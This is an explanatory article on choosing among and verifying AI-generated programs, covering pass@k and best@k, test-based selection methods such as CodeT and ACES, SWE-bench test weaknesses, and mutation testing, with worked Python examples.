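# Selecting and Verifying AI-Generated Code, Including Safety-Critical Software

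## Choosing a program and deciding whether to accept it

A language model is a statistical system, trained on large amounts of text and source code, that can turn a written request into a program. The program may be wrong, and the model will often write a different one if given the same request again. Developers and researchers use this variation by requesting several versions and choosing among them. Selecting and verifying AI-generated code means making that choice and finding out whether the chosen program does what it should. The methods include ordinary software tests, models that read and score code, and mathematical proof.

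A *candidate* is a program or patch (a set of edits to existing code) that a model produced for a given task. Anyone with several candidates must decide which is best and whether that one is good enough to use. Comparing the candidates cannot answer the second question, because the best of ten programs may still be wrong.

People usually sample a model many times because it succeeds only intermittently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and shows three programming tasks on which a single Codex sample had probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 of passing the tests. If attempts are independent, ten tries at the middle task give about an 84% chance of at least one success, and a hundred tries at the hardest give about 39%.

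Extra attempts also guard against an unlucky run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured this for coding agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. The agents had to build a predictive model, scored by AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A fixed rule kept the best attempt that complied with the task's conditions. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of AUC by 0.024 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

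### A small function and its tests

One Codex task asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions. This description is a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do, which can be written as prose, tests or logic. The prose leaves unclear whether the first number is in position 0 or position 1. The original task includes an example in which the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12, which shows that counting starts at 0.

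*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche et al., 2026) treats prose as an informal specification that loses part of what its writer intended, and a test suite as an executable specification. It also derives a limit on how much a model can improve by running its code and reading the results. Running the code cannot remove the part of the error that comes from ambiguity in the prose.

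Here are three candidates for the task:

```python
import math

def candidate_a(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs[::2] if x % 2 == 1)

def candidate_b(xs):
    return sum(xs[::2])

def candidate_c(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs[::2] if math.fmod(x, 2) == 1)
```

Candidate A is correct. Candidate B doesn't check whether numbers are odd. Candidate C does, but it uses a remainder function that returns −1 for negative odd numbers, so it leaves them out of the sum.

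A *test* runs a candidate on an input and checks the output. The *oracle* is whatever determines the right output, such as an expected value that a person worked out by hand or a trusted reference program. A *pass matrix* records which candidates pass which tests. In the matrix below, the first three tests are the examples from the original task, and the fourth is new.

| Input and expected output | A | B | C |
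|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 → 12 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 → 9 | pass | pass | pass |
| 30, 13, 24, 321 → 0 | pass | fail | pass |
| −3, 8, 7, 1 → 4 | pass | pass | fail |

With only the top two tests, all three candidates tie, and a random pick is right one time in three. The third test removes B. C passes every example in the original task, and only the negative number shows that it is wrong. A wrong candidate that passes a check, as C does here, is called a *false accept*.

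A check can also reject a correct candidate, which is called a *false reject*. Suppose someone adds a test that feeds in an empty list and expects an error message. A returns 0, so it would fail this test. But A is still correct, because the specification requires the input list to be non-empty and so allows any output for an empty one.

A *learned verifier* is a model trained or prompted to judge whether a candidate is correct. It might flag the odd choice of remainder function in candidate C even if no test contains a negative number. It might just as easily approve C, or score A lower for being terse.

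### pass@k and best@k

The standard measure of what sampling can achieve is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled candidates is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number n of samples for each task, counting the c that are correct, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain only wrong candidates, and one minus that share is the chance of a group with at least one correct candidate in it. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

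If n = 10 samples include c = 3 correct ones, then for k = 1 the fraction of groups containing only wrong candidates is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only wrong candidates, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues warn that calculating pass@5 from the observed success rate of 0.3, as 1 − 0.7⁵ or about 0.83, gives a biased estimate. This method treats a rate from ten samples as exact, and its result is too low on average.

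pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct candidate, and in ordinary use nobody can do so for certain. *best@k* drops the assumption: it is the share of tasks on which the one candidate selected from k is correct. In the example, a selector that picks at random from five candidates is right 30% of the time, exactly as if the model had written one program. A perfect selector would reach 92%. Real selectors usually land somewhere between, though a bad one can do worse than random. No selector can beat pass@k, so the gap between pass@k and best@k is what better selection can still gain. Anything above pass@k needs a better generator or more samples.

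### From Codex to AlphaCode

In 2021 there was already a wide gap between generating a correct program and selecting it. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, their set of 164 small Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample, and with a hundred samples per task, at least one passed on 70.2%. They then tried selecting a sample without the tests, using a further-trained version called Codex-S that solved 37.7% with one sample. Choosing the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a word or fragment of a word) solved 44.5%. Perfect selection from the same hundred samples would have solved 77.5%, so this rule achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement over a single sample.

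"Correct" in these figures means that a program passed the benchmark's tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) later checked by hand one passing program for each of 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had solved, and found that 30% of the programs were wrong (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Early pass@k scores therefore probably count some wrong programs as successes.

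AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, sampled far more programs, up to a million per problem. Its designers allowed it only ten submissions per problem, to mimic the contest penalty for wrong answers, so its success depended heavily on which programs it chose. The system first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A second model then generated new inputs, and the system grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on them. This step didn't require knowing the correct outputs, because it only compared programs with each other. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

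The largest model with this grouping solved 34.2% of the validation problems, using a million samples per problem. Li and colleagues reported scores as n@k, the share of problems solved with n submissions from k samples. In this notation, best@k is the case n = 1, and pass@k is the case n = k. Filtering and grouping both helped, but scores remained far below what perfect selection would achieve.

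The same pattern appeared again in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which studied repeated sampling across mathematics, code and formal proofs. According to the summary in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the share of tasks with at least one correct sample grew roughly as a power law in the number of samples, while the share solved by majority voting or by scoring with a learned model levelled off well below that.

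### How SWE-bench works

Much of the recent evidence about selection comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real software maintenance. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

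A task has four parts:

- the issue, a bug report or feature request with an average length of 195 words;
- the reference patch, which is the code change that the human developers merged, on average about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000;
- the fail-to-pass tests, at least one per task, which fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place;
- the pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the patch and show whether a change has broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 tests of this kind.

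The model receives the issue and the old codebase but not the tests. Its patch can be quite different from the reference, because it only has to pass all the tests. In the terms above, the issue is the prose specification and the tests are the check. If the selector never runs the tests, they are also *held-out tests*, meaning tests that neither the generator nor the selection procedure has used.

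SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. Three people read each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to exclude it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on this subset because many of the remaining tests rejected correct patches and because models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training.

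Scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore a poor guide to how well a new model programs. The flawed tests have less effect on a comparison of two selectors on the same set of patches, since they apply to both. Such a comparison can still be distorted, because a verifier that has memorised the reference patch could recognise a good candidate without evaluating it.

With that reservation, the benchmark gives a recent measurement of the gap. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, write eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0%. Their selector, which used models first to reject patches and then to compare the survivors in pairs, solved 76.4%. They express such results as the share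 of the gap recovered:

(best@k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

That is 9.4 out of 12 points here, or 78%. Doubling the number of patches to sixteen raised the ceiling only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

However, recovery varies widely. With patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, perfect selection would have solved almost the same share of tasks, 79.2%, but the selector recovered just 24% of the gap. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the comparing model read the project's code, recovery rose to 40% on the same patches, so the improvement came entirely from better evidence about them.

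Very large pools make the ceiling on selection look even higher. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. They found at least one success on 98.9% of tasks, far more than any single system solved. But a pool of that size also gives wrong solutions many more chances to pass the benchmark's tests.

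### Whether the best candidate is good enough

A selector that must always return a program will return a wrong one whenever no candidate is correct. This is common on hard tasks. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small model produced no correct program for 57% of the tasks in one benchmark, even after 500 attempts. The alternative is *abstention*, which means returning no program when there isn't enough evidence that any candidate is correct.

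Sampling until some candidate passes the tests does not make the accepted program more likely to be correct, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows. Suppose that 17% of a model's samples are correct and pass, another 3% are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. The first sample to pass is then wrong with probability 3/20, or 15%. More attempts make it more likely that some sample passes, but only a better check can lower that 15%. If the model cannot solve a task at all, every candidate that passes is a false accept.

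Code that passes sound tests may also fall short of what users need. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked open-source maintainers to review patches by AI agents as they would any other contribution. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The study was small, with 296 contributions, four maintainers and three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after comments, and it does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

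The amount of evidence needed to accept a program depends on how much damage it would do if it were wrong. If a correct program brings a benefit G and a wrong one does damage L, using a candidate is worthwhile only when its probability of being correct exceeds L/(G + L). For a script that somebody will run once and look over, L may be no larger than G, so a candidate that is more likely right than wrong is good enough. If the damage is 999 times the benefit, the probability must exceed 99.9%, so test results that justify accepting a patch in the first case may not be enough in the second.

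Developers start with the evidence that is easiest to gather. They run their existing tests on every candidate, because running code takes little compute and eliminates most of the wrong programs. They then improve the tests by adding inputs on which the remaining candidates behave differently and correcting any wrong expected results. A learned verifier scores the candidates that remain, and a rule combines its scores with the test results. Next, the developers measure the whole procedure on tasks with held-out tests to learn how often it returns a wrong program. Where a failure could injure someone, that error rate will usually be too high or too uncertain, and they need stronger evidence: programs written independently of one another, analysis of the code without running it, formal proof, and the records that safety standards require.

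## Selecting candidates by running tests

The simplest selection rule is to discard every candidate that fails a test whose expected output can be trusted. Such tests come from a project's existing test suite or from worked examples in the task description. There are usually only a few, so many candidates can pass them all, as happened with AlphaCode.

Even a few trusted tests help select correct programs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with about 2.6 public tests each. The model solved 28.6% of the problems with one attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts per problem raised this to 46.0% using only the public tests, 43.0% using only 32 tests that the model wrote itself, and 46.2% using both.

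Once the trusted tests have been used, a model can write more, but it may get the expected outputs wrong. Discarding every candidate that fails a generated test would be risky, because one incorrect test could remove all the correct programs. The usual rule is instead to run every candidate on every generated test and choose the one that passes the most.

Counting passes gives every test equal weight, although generated tests differ a great deal. Menet and colleagues examined 261,566 tests written by Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Only 0.06% were empty, asserting just that true is true. On most tests, either the majority of programs passed or the majority failed. A test that most programs fail may be catching a common fault, or its expected output may be wrong.

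### Grouping candidates that behave alike

Like AlphaCode's grouping step, MBR-Exec (Shi et al., 2022) compares the programs with each other. It runs all the candidates on the same inputs and selects the one whose outputs agree most with the others'. The name refers to minimum Bayes risk, a statistical rule for choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss. Here the loss is disagreement between outputs. If two programs count as agreeing only when they match on every input, MBR-Exec selects a program from the largest group of programs with identical outputs.

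Both methods assume that correct programs agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If many candidates make the same mistake, the largest group is wrong.

CodeT, a method by Bei Chen and colleagues (2023), groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of candidates in it by the number of tests each one passes. A large group can therefore outscore a single program that passes slightly more tests.

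Suppose that a model has written five new programs, A to E, for the task of adding up the odd numbers in even positions. It has also written four tests, with these results:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Candidate D passes four tests; A, B and C pass three each; and E passes one. Counting passes therefore selects D. CodeT gives the group of A, B and C a score of 3 × 3 = 9, D a score of 1 × 4 = 4 and E a score of 1, so it selects one of A, B and C.

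To see which rule is right, suppose that the input of test 4 is the list −3, 8, 7, 1. The correct answer is 4. A program with the faulty remainder function leaves out −3 and returns 7. At least two situations would produce this matrix:

- **A shared fault.** Test 4 expects 4. A, B and C all use the faulty remainder function and return 7, while D is correct.
- **A bad test.** Test 4 expects 7, because the model made the same slip when it worked out the answer. A, B and C are correct and return 4, while D has the fault and returns 7.

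In both cases, E can be the same useless program, which returns 12 for any list. The two cases produce identical passes and failures, so no rule that uses only the pass matrix can distinguish them. A person can determine which case it is by comparing test 4 with the specification, which takes less than a minute for this task.

### Weighting unreliable tests

Without that check, a selector needs assumptions about how often programs and tests are wrong. A Bayesian method expresses these assumptions as probabilities and uses them to calculate which explanation of the matrix is more likely.

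A simplified calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Let each of A, B, C and D have the remainder fault with probability q, let the model make the same slip in test 4 with probability r, and treat all of these events as independent. A shared fault requires three faulty programs, one sound program and a sound test, which has probability q³(1−q)(1−r). A bad test requires one faulty program, three sound ones and a slip in the test, which has probability q(1−q)³r. The odds in favour of A, B and C are the ratio of the two:

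r(1−q)² / ((1−r)q²)

If q and r are both 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, B and C. If the task leads 60% of programs to make the same mistake, q rises to 0.6 and the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of D.

B4, which Mouxiang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, groups candidates with identical test results, uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate the probability that each group is the correct one, and selects the most probable group. Menet and colleagues tested B4 on ten programs and ten test suites that Qwen3-235B generated for each task. It did no better overall than a much simpler rule, which selects the program with the highest average share of tests passed. On a quantum-programming benchmark, the simpler rule solved 63.2% of tasks and B4 solved 60.6%. On a set of hard tasks that use many software libraries, the figures were 35.4% and 33.2%. On problems from LeetCode, a site for programming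 exercises, both solved about 25%.

*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix itself to estimate how useful each test is. The paper argues that a test can help with selection even if its expected output is wrong. Its usefulness depends on its *discriminative power*, the share of correct candidates that pass it minus the share of wrong candidates that pass it. This value is zero for a test that every candidate passes. It is negative for a test that wrong candidates pass more often than correct ones, and counting such a test makes selection worse.

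The best weights would be proportional to discriminative power, with zero weight for tests on which it is negative. Nobody can calculate this directly without knowing which candidates are correct, so ACES estimates it in four steps:

1. Set one test aside and rank the candidates by how many of the other tests they pass.
2. Form every pair in which one candidate passed the set-aside test and the other failed it.
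3. Find the share of pairs in which the candidate that passed also ranks higher, counting a tie as half. A share of 0.5 means that the test has no relation to the ranking.
4. Subtract 0.5 and multiply the result by p(1−p), where p is the share of candidates that pass the test. Replace a negative result with zero.

The multiplication in step 4 corrects a distortion. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected share in step 3, minus 0.5, equals

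d × (A − ½) × π(1−π) / (p(1−p))

where d is the test's discriminative power, π is the share of candidates that are correct, and A is the probability that the other tests rank a correct candidate above a wrong one. Multiplying by p(1−p) cancels the denominator. With many tests, the remaining factors besides d are almost the same for every test, so the weights are on average proportional to d.

The proof assumes that, once a candidate's correctness is known, its result on one test gives no information about its result on another. Candidates that share a fault violate this assumption because they fail the same tests. A must also exceed one half, or the ranking favours wrong programs and the method gives weight to misleading tests. Sun and colleagues guarantee that A is large enough by requiring the average discriminative power to exceed a threshold, about 0.07 for 500 tests. Among tasks with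 both correct and wrong candidates, 83% met this condition on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks.

In the five-program matrix, ACES ignores test 1 because every program passes it. It gives tests 2 and 3 a weight of 0.08 each and test 4 a weight of 0.02. A, B and C then score 0.16 and D scores 0.18, so ACES still selects D. No set of positive weights could put A above D, because D passes every test that A passes. Weighting can correct for bad tests only when the correct candidates pass some tests that the wrong ones fail.

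The four steps describe ACES-C, which calculates the weights once. A second version, ACES-O, keeps adjusting the weights and recalculates the ranking each time. Sun and colleagues constructed a small example in which four of ten tests strongly favoured wrong programs. ACES-C gave weight to only two of the six useful tests and still ranked a wrong program above one of the correct ones. ACES-O ranked all three correct programs at the top.

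In the main experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote about 200 programs and 500 tests per task. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the selected program was correct. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval tasks with stricter tests.

| Selection rule | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 |
| MBR-Exec | 72.96 | 62.12 | 70.79 |
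| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 |
| Most tests passed | 80.49 | 69.51 | 68.62 |
| ACES-C | 82.93 | 71.34 | 71.19 |
| ACES-O | 84.15 | 74.39 | 72.37 |

Counting passed tests beat CodeT on the first two benchmarks but lost to it on MBPP, so the ranking of these older methods depends on the tasks. On HumanEval, ACES-O solved six more of the 164 tasks than counting did. Its settings differed between benchmarks, whereas ACES-C has no settings to adjust.

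Results with newer models were less consistent. On LeetCode problems, counting passes scored 17.1% for programs from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, worse than the 20.7% for no selection. ACES-C scored 25.0%, but ACES-O scored only 19.7%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, ACES-O did worse than counting passes. ACES-C beat both counting passes and no selection for all three models compared, which makes it a safer choice than ACES-O on difficult tasks.

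Neither version works on a task where most tests are misleading. In the group of MBPP tasks with the worst tests, no rule selected a correct program on more than one task out of 14.

### Partial agreement between programs

AlphaCode and CodeT place two programs in the same group only if their results match on every test. A single difference separates them, whether it reflects a real fault, an edge case that the specification leaves open or a bad test. Menet and colleagues studied a more gradual measure. They define the similarity of two programs as

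(expected share of tests on which the programs give the same result)ˢ

With s = 1, two programs that agree on 90% of tests have a similarity of 0.9. As s grows, the similarity of programs that disagree on any test shrinks towards zero, which gives the all-or-nothing grouping used by AlphaCode and CodeT.

Their main theorem compares how noisy partial and exact agreement are when a selector has only a limited number of tests. It uses the signal-to-noise ratio, an estimate's squared mean divided by its variance. With m independently generated test suites, the ratio for partial agreement is at least m² times the ratio for exact agreement.

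If two programs agree on 90% of all possible tests and are run on ten suites of one test each, the observed share of agreement will average 0.9 and usually fall between 0.8 and 1. The exact measure will be 1 in about 35% of repetitions, when the programs agree on all ten tests, and 0 in the rest. The signal-to-noise ratio is 90 for the observed share and about 0.54 for the exact measure.

The average share of tests passed is a steadier measure than a count of the test suites a program passes completely, but it can be less accurate. A program that fails on one rare input agrees with the correct programs almost everywhere, so the failure hardly lowers its average. Menet and colleagues found that the stricter count ranked programs by true correctness slightly better than the average did. On LeetCode with five suites, the rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 respectively. The average still gave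 better selection results, which Menet and colleagues attribute to its signal-to-noise ratio being about a hundred times higher.

Replacing exact with partial agreement can also change which program wins. In the five-program matrix, A matches B and C on all four tests, D on three, and E on two, including test 4, which A and E both fail. Counting each program's agreement with itself, the total is 4.25 for A and 3.5 for D. Multiplying each total by the number of tests passed, as CodeT does, gives 12.75 for A and 14 for D. The partial-agreement version of CodeT therefore selects D, whereas the original selects A, B or C.

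Menet and colleagues tested the rules with ten programs and ten test suites per task. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a randomly chosen program solved 42.0% of the quantum-programming tasks. CodeT solved 51.3% with exact agreement and 54.1% with partial agreement. Choosing the program that completely passed the most suites solved 48.5%, and choosing the one with the highest average share of tests passed also solved 54.1%. Partial agreement did not help MBR-Exec, which solved 47.7% with exact agreement and 47.1% with partial agreement. The average share of tests passed is therefore a strong rule for pass-or-fail results, and it requires no grouping.

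All these methods run every candidate on every test, so doubling both the candidates and the tests quadruples the number of runs. In one experiment, generating the programs and their tests took about 12.7 hours, and running the programs took about 21.5 hours. A rule that selects well with few tests saves much of that time.

### When more generated tests help

More tests improve selection by counting only if correct candidates pass them more often than wrong candidates do. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on the chance of choosing a wrong program. Let u be the share of generated tests with a wrong expected output. For each wrong candidate, take the share of tests that have the right expected output and that the candidate fails. Let v be the smallest of these shares, which belongs to the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch. With N candidates and K tests, the probability of selecting a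 wrong candidate is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K(v − u)² / 2)

provided that v is larger than u, the tests are independent, their inputs are valid and at least one candidate is correct.

The proof uses a correct candidate's lead over one wrong candidate, meaning how many more tests the correct one passes. A sound test that the wrong candidate fails adds one to the lead. Only a test with a wrong expected output can reduce it, so the average lead after K tests is at least K(v − u). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent quantities, limits the chance that the actual lead is zero or negative. Adding up this limit for at most N − 1 wrong candidates gives the bound.

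Suppose there are 16 candidates, 10% of tests are wrong, and 30% catch the wrong program that is hardest to detect. The bound guarantees a probability of error below 5% only with at least 286 tests. If the difference between v and u falls from 0.2 to 0.1, this rises to about 1,140 tests. Xu and colleagues generated one test per candidate in their main experiments. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, the bound is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless the difference is larger than 0.58. The bound is mainly useful for showing that increasing the difference between v and u reduces the bound more than increasing the number of tests by the same proportion.

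Faults on rare inputs also make the guarantee hard to meet. If a wrong program fails on only 1% of tests, u must be below 1% for the guarantee to apply. The independence of the tests is also doubtful, because one model writes them all and may repeat a mistake. If it keeps miscalculating the expected answers for negative numbers, each new test on negative numbers increases the lead of a program with the same fault over a correct one.

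### Training a model to write better tests

Xu and colleagues trained models to lower u and then to raise v. Each model learned to write both programs and tests, using 6,318 competition problems with known correct solutions. In the first stage, the model earned a reward for each test that the known solution passed, unless it had copied the test from the problem description. This teaches the model to write accurate tests, but easy tests earn as much reward as difficult ones.

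In the second stage, the model saw one of its own recent wrong programs and earned a reward only if the known solution passed the new test and the wrong program failed it. The smaller model earned almost no rewards when it started with this harder task, so training moved to the second stage only when about 75% of the generated tests were accurate. The method needs known solutions during training, but not when the model later writes tests for new problems.

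Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on TACO, a benchmark of competition problems, from 14.4% to 24.1%. Selecting from 16 programs with the model's own tests raised the rate to 35.4%, a gain of 11.3 points, compared with 4.3 points from selection before training. Using four tests per program instead of one raised the rate to 36.4%.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to write programs did not teach it to write good tests. After that training, selection added less than one point on TACO, compared with 7.5 points after training on tests alone and 8.2 after training on both. The second training stage also helped the 7-billion-parameter model. With a trusted test already in use, generated tests added 0.9 points after training on accuracy alone and 3.1 after both stages. The trusted test was one of the benchmark's own evaluation tests, so the scores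 themselves are somewhat too high.

Tests from an unsuitable source can be worse than none. Xu and colleagues selected among the trained model's programs on TACO using tests from CodeRM-8B, a separate model built to write tests, and got 23.7%, slightly below the 24.1% for a single attempt.

### Ambiguous task descriptions

Even a model that writes good tests can misread the task. If it misreads a vague sentence the same way in both its programs and its tests, the tests will favour the programs that share the misreading, and adding more tests will not help.

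Menet and colleagues estimated how much worse a model does when it relies on tests it wrote itself. They had Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, using results from either the benchmark's tests or its own. On the hard tasks with many libraries, its final score was 63.8% with the benchmark's tests and 33.1% with its own. On quantum programming, the scores were 72.3% and 56.2%. On LeetCode, it scored 72.1% with both. LeetCode descriptions usually contain example inputs and outputs, which the other two benchmarks lack.

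These gaps fit their theorem that running code cannot remove errors caused by an ambiguous description. The theorem treats the model as an idealised learner and covers revising code rather than selecting from finished candidates. Selection with generated tests has a similar limit, since the tests come from the same description.

The measured gaps probably overstate the effect of ambiguity, because they also reflect the model's weakness at writing tests. GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, MiniMax-M2.1, improved when they saw results from the benchmark's tests but hardly improved with results from tests they wrote themselves. The descriptions were the same in both cases, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the difference.

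When Menet and colleagues clarified the quantum-programming tasks with explanations and input-output examples, the improvement from revising with self-written tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. They also propose measuring how often two successive programs still behave differently after several rounds, as a warning sign that requires no trusted tests. This happened 27% of the time on the tasks with many libraries and 12% on the quantum-programming tasks, not far from the measured gaps of 31 and 16 points. When the rate is high, a coding tool could ask the user to clarify the task before generating more programs.

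## Finding and repairing incomplete tests

Developers can also improve the tests, but they first need to know what is wrong, because different faults need different repairs.

Some code may never run during testing, so a mistake there cannot change any test result. Other code runs, but the tests would not reveal a wrong result. Right and wrong programs may agree on the chosen inputs, or the *assertion*, the statement that compares the actual output with the expected one, may check too little of the output. Both problems cause false accepts, in which a wrong program passes, and these become more likely as the number of candidates grows. A test can also cause false rejects by requiring behaviour that the specification never asked for, such as an exact error message.

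A coverage tool finds unrun code by recording which lines and branches (the alternative paths after a condition) the tests execute. Safety standards set coverage requirements, but full coverage gives little evidence about the other faults. For example, Candidate C, the function from earlier that leaves out negative odd numbers, has only one line of logic. The task's first example, the list 5, 8, 7, 1, executes all of it, and the function returns the right answer.

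### Missing inputs in SWE-bench

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular patch, and had no reason to consider other possible patches.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of more self-contained bug fixes. The model narrowed down where a new test belonged, from file to function to line, then wrote it. UTBoost ran the new tests on the reference patch and on AI patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were at fault.

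UTBoost found insufficient tests on 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. On these tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%). These rates cover only the tasks with insufficient tests, not either benchmark as a whole. The remaining tasks may also have weak tests. UTBoost needs at least one passing AI patch to compare with the reference, and it had one for about 75% of Lite tasks and 82% of Verified tasks.

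One of the weak tests comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to points with x and y values, and the issue asked for it to cope with missing data. The original test covers only the case where x and y are both missing. A patch from an IBM agent passed. It removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. Here is what that does to some small sets of data:

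| Missing values | x | y | What the patch keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y in the same row | 1, 2, –, 4 | 2, 4, –, 8 | 1, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 8, correctly paired |
| x only | 1, 2, –, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | three x values and four y values, so it raises an error |
| x and y in different rows | 1, –, 3, 4 | 2, 4, –, 8 | 1, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 8, wrongly paired |

UTBoost's new test covers the case where only x is missing, and the patch fails it. The result in the last row of the table is inferred from reading the patch and is arguably worse. The lengths match, so the function raises no error and fits its curve to a point, (3, 4), that was never in the data.

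A coverage report on the IBM patch would have shown that the original test never ran the line that raises the error. A report on a correct patch might have shown no untested lines, because code that simply drops every incomplete row doesn't have that line.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. Some log entries for Django, a framework for building websites, run over two lines, and the program incorrectly treated a comment as a test name. Correcting the program exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. Before anyone improves a test suite, it is worth checking that tests recorded as passed actually ran and passed.

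### Mutation testing

Developers rarely know in advance which inputs their tests are missing. Mutation testing looks for them by making small deliberate changes to a program believed to be correct, each of which produces a *mutant*. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise the mutant survives, and the tests may have a gap.

The table shows six mutants of candidate A, the correct program for adding up odd numbers in even positions, and their results on the three examples in the original task.

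| Change to candidate A | Result |
|---|---|
| Start from position 1 instead of position 0 | caught |
| Take every third number instead of every second | caught |
| Ignore the last number in the list | caught, by the second example only |
| Remove the check for odd numbers | caught, by the third example only |
| Replace `x % 2 == 1` with `x % 2 >= 1` | survives |
| Replace `x % 2` with `math.fmod(x, 2)` | survives |

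The fifth mutant is *equivalent*: for whole numbers in Python, `x % 2` is always 0 or 1, so the change has no effect and no test could catch it. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

This gives 4/(6 − 1), or 80%. Someone who missed the equivalent mutant would calculate 4/6, or 67%, and might waste time looking for a test that cannot exist. No procedure can recognise equivalent mutants in every case, so the score usually depends partly on judgement.

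The sixth mutant is candidate C. A simple mutation tool, which swaps operators and changes constants, would probably not have produced it. Without C among the mutants, the score would have been 4/4, or 100%, and C would still have passed every test.

Adding the test −3, 8, 7, 1 → 4 catches C and raises the score on all six mutants to 100%. The tests are still incomplete, because a program that checks `abs(math.fmod(x, 2)) == 1` passes all four but leaves out the odd number 9,007,199,254,740,993. `math.fmod` first converts its input to a floating-point number, which cannot hold this value exactly, so the value is rounded to an even number. A perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch the faults someone chose to insert.

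### Surviving variants of the reference patch

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a tool called PROBE to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. PROBE uses mutants, which are variants of the reference patch, to find gaps in the tests and then fill them. A set of 32 fixed rules makes small edits to the patch, such as forcing a condition to be false or changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, also writes ten versions per task meant to look like plausible developer mistakes. PROBE discards duplicates and variants that a model judges equivalent to the reference, then runs the benchmark's tests on the rest.

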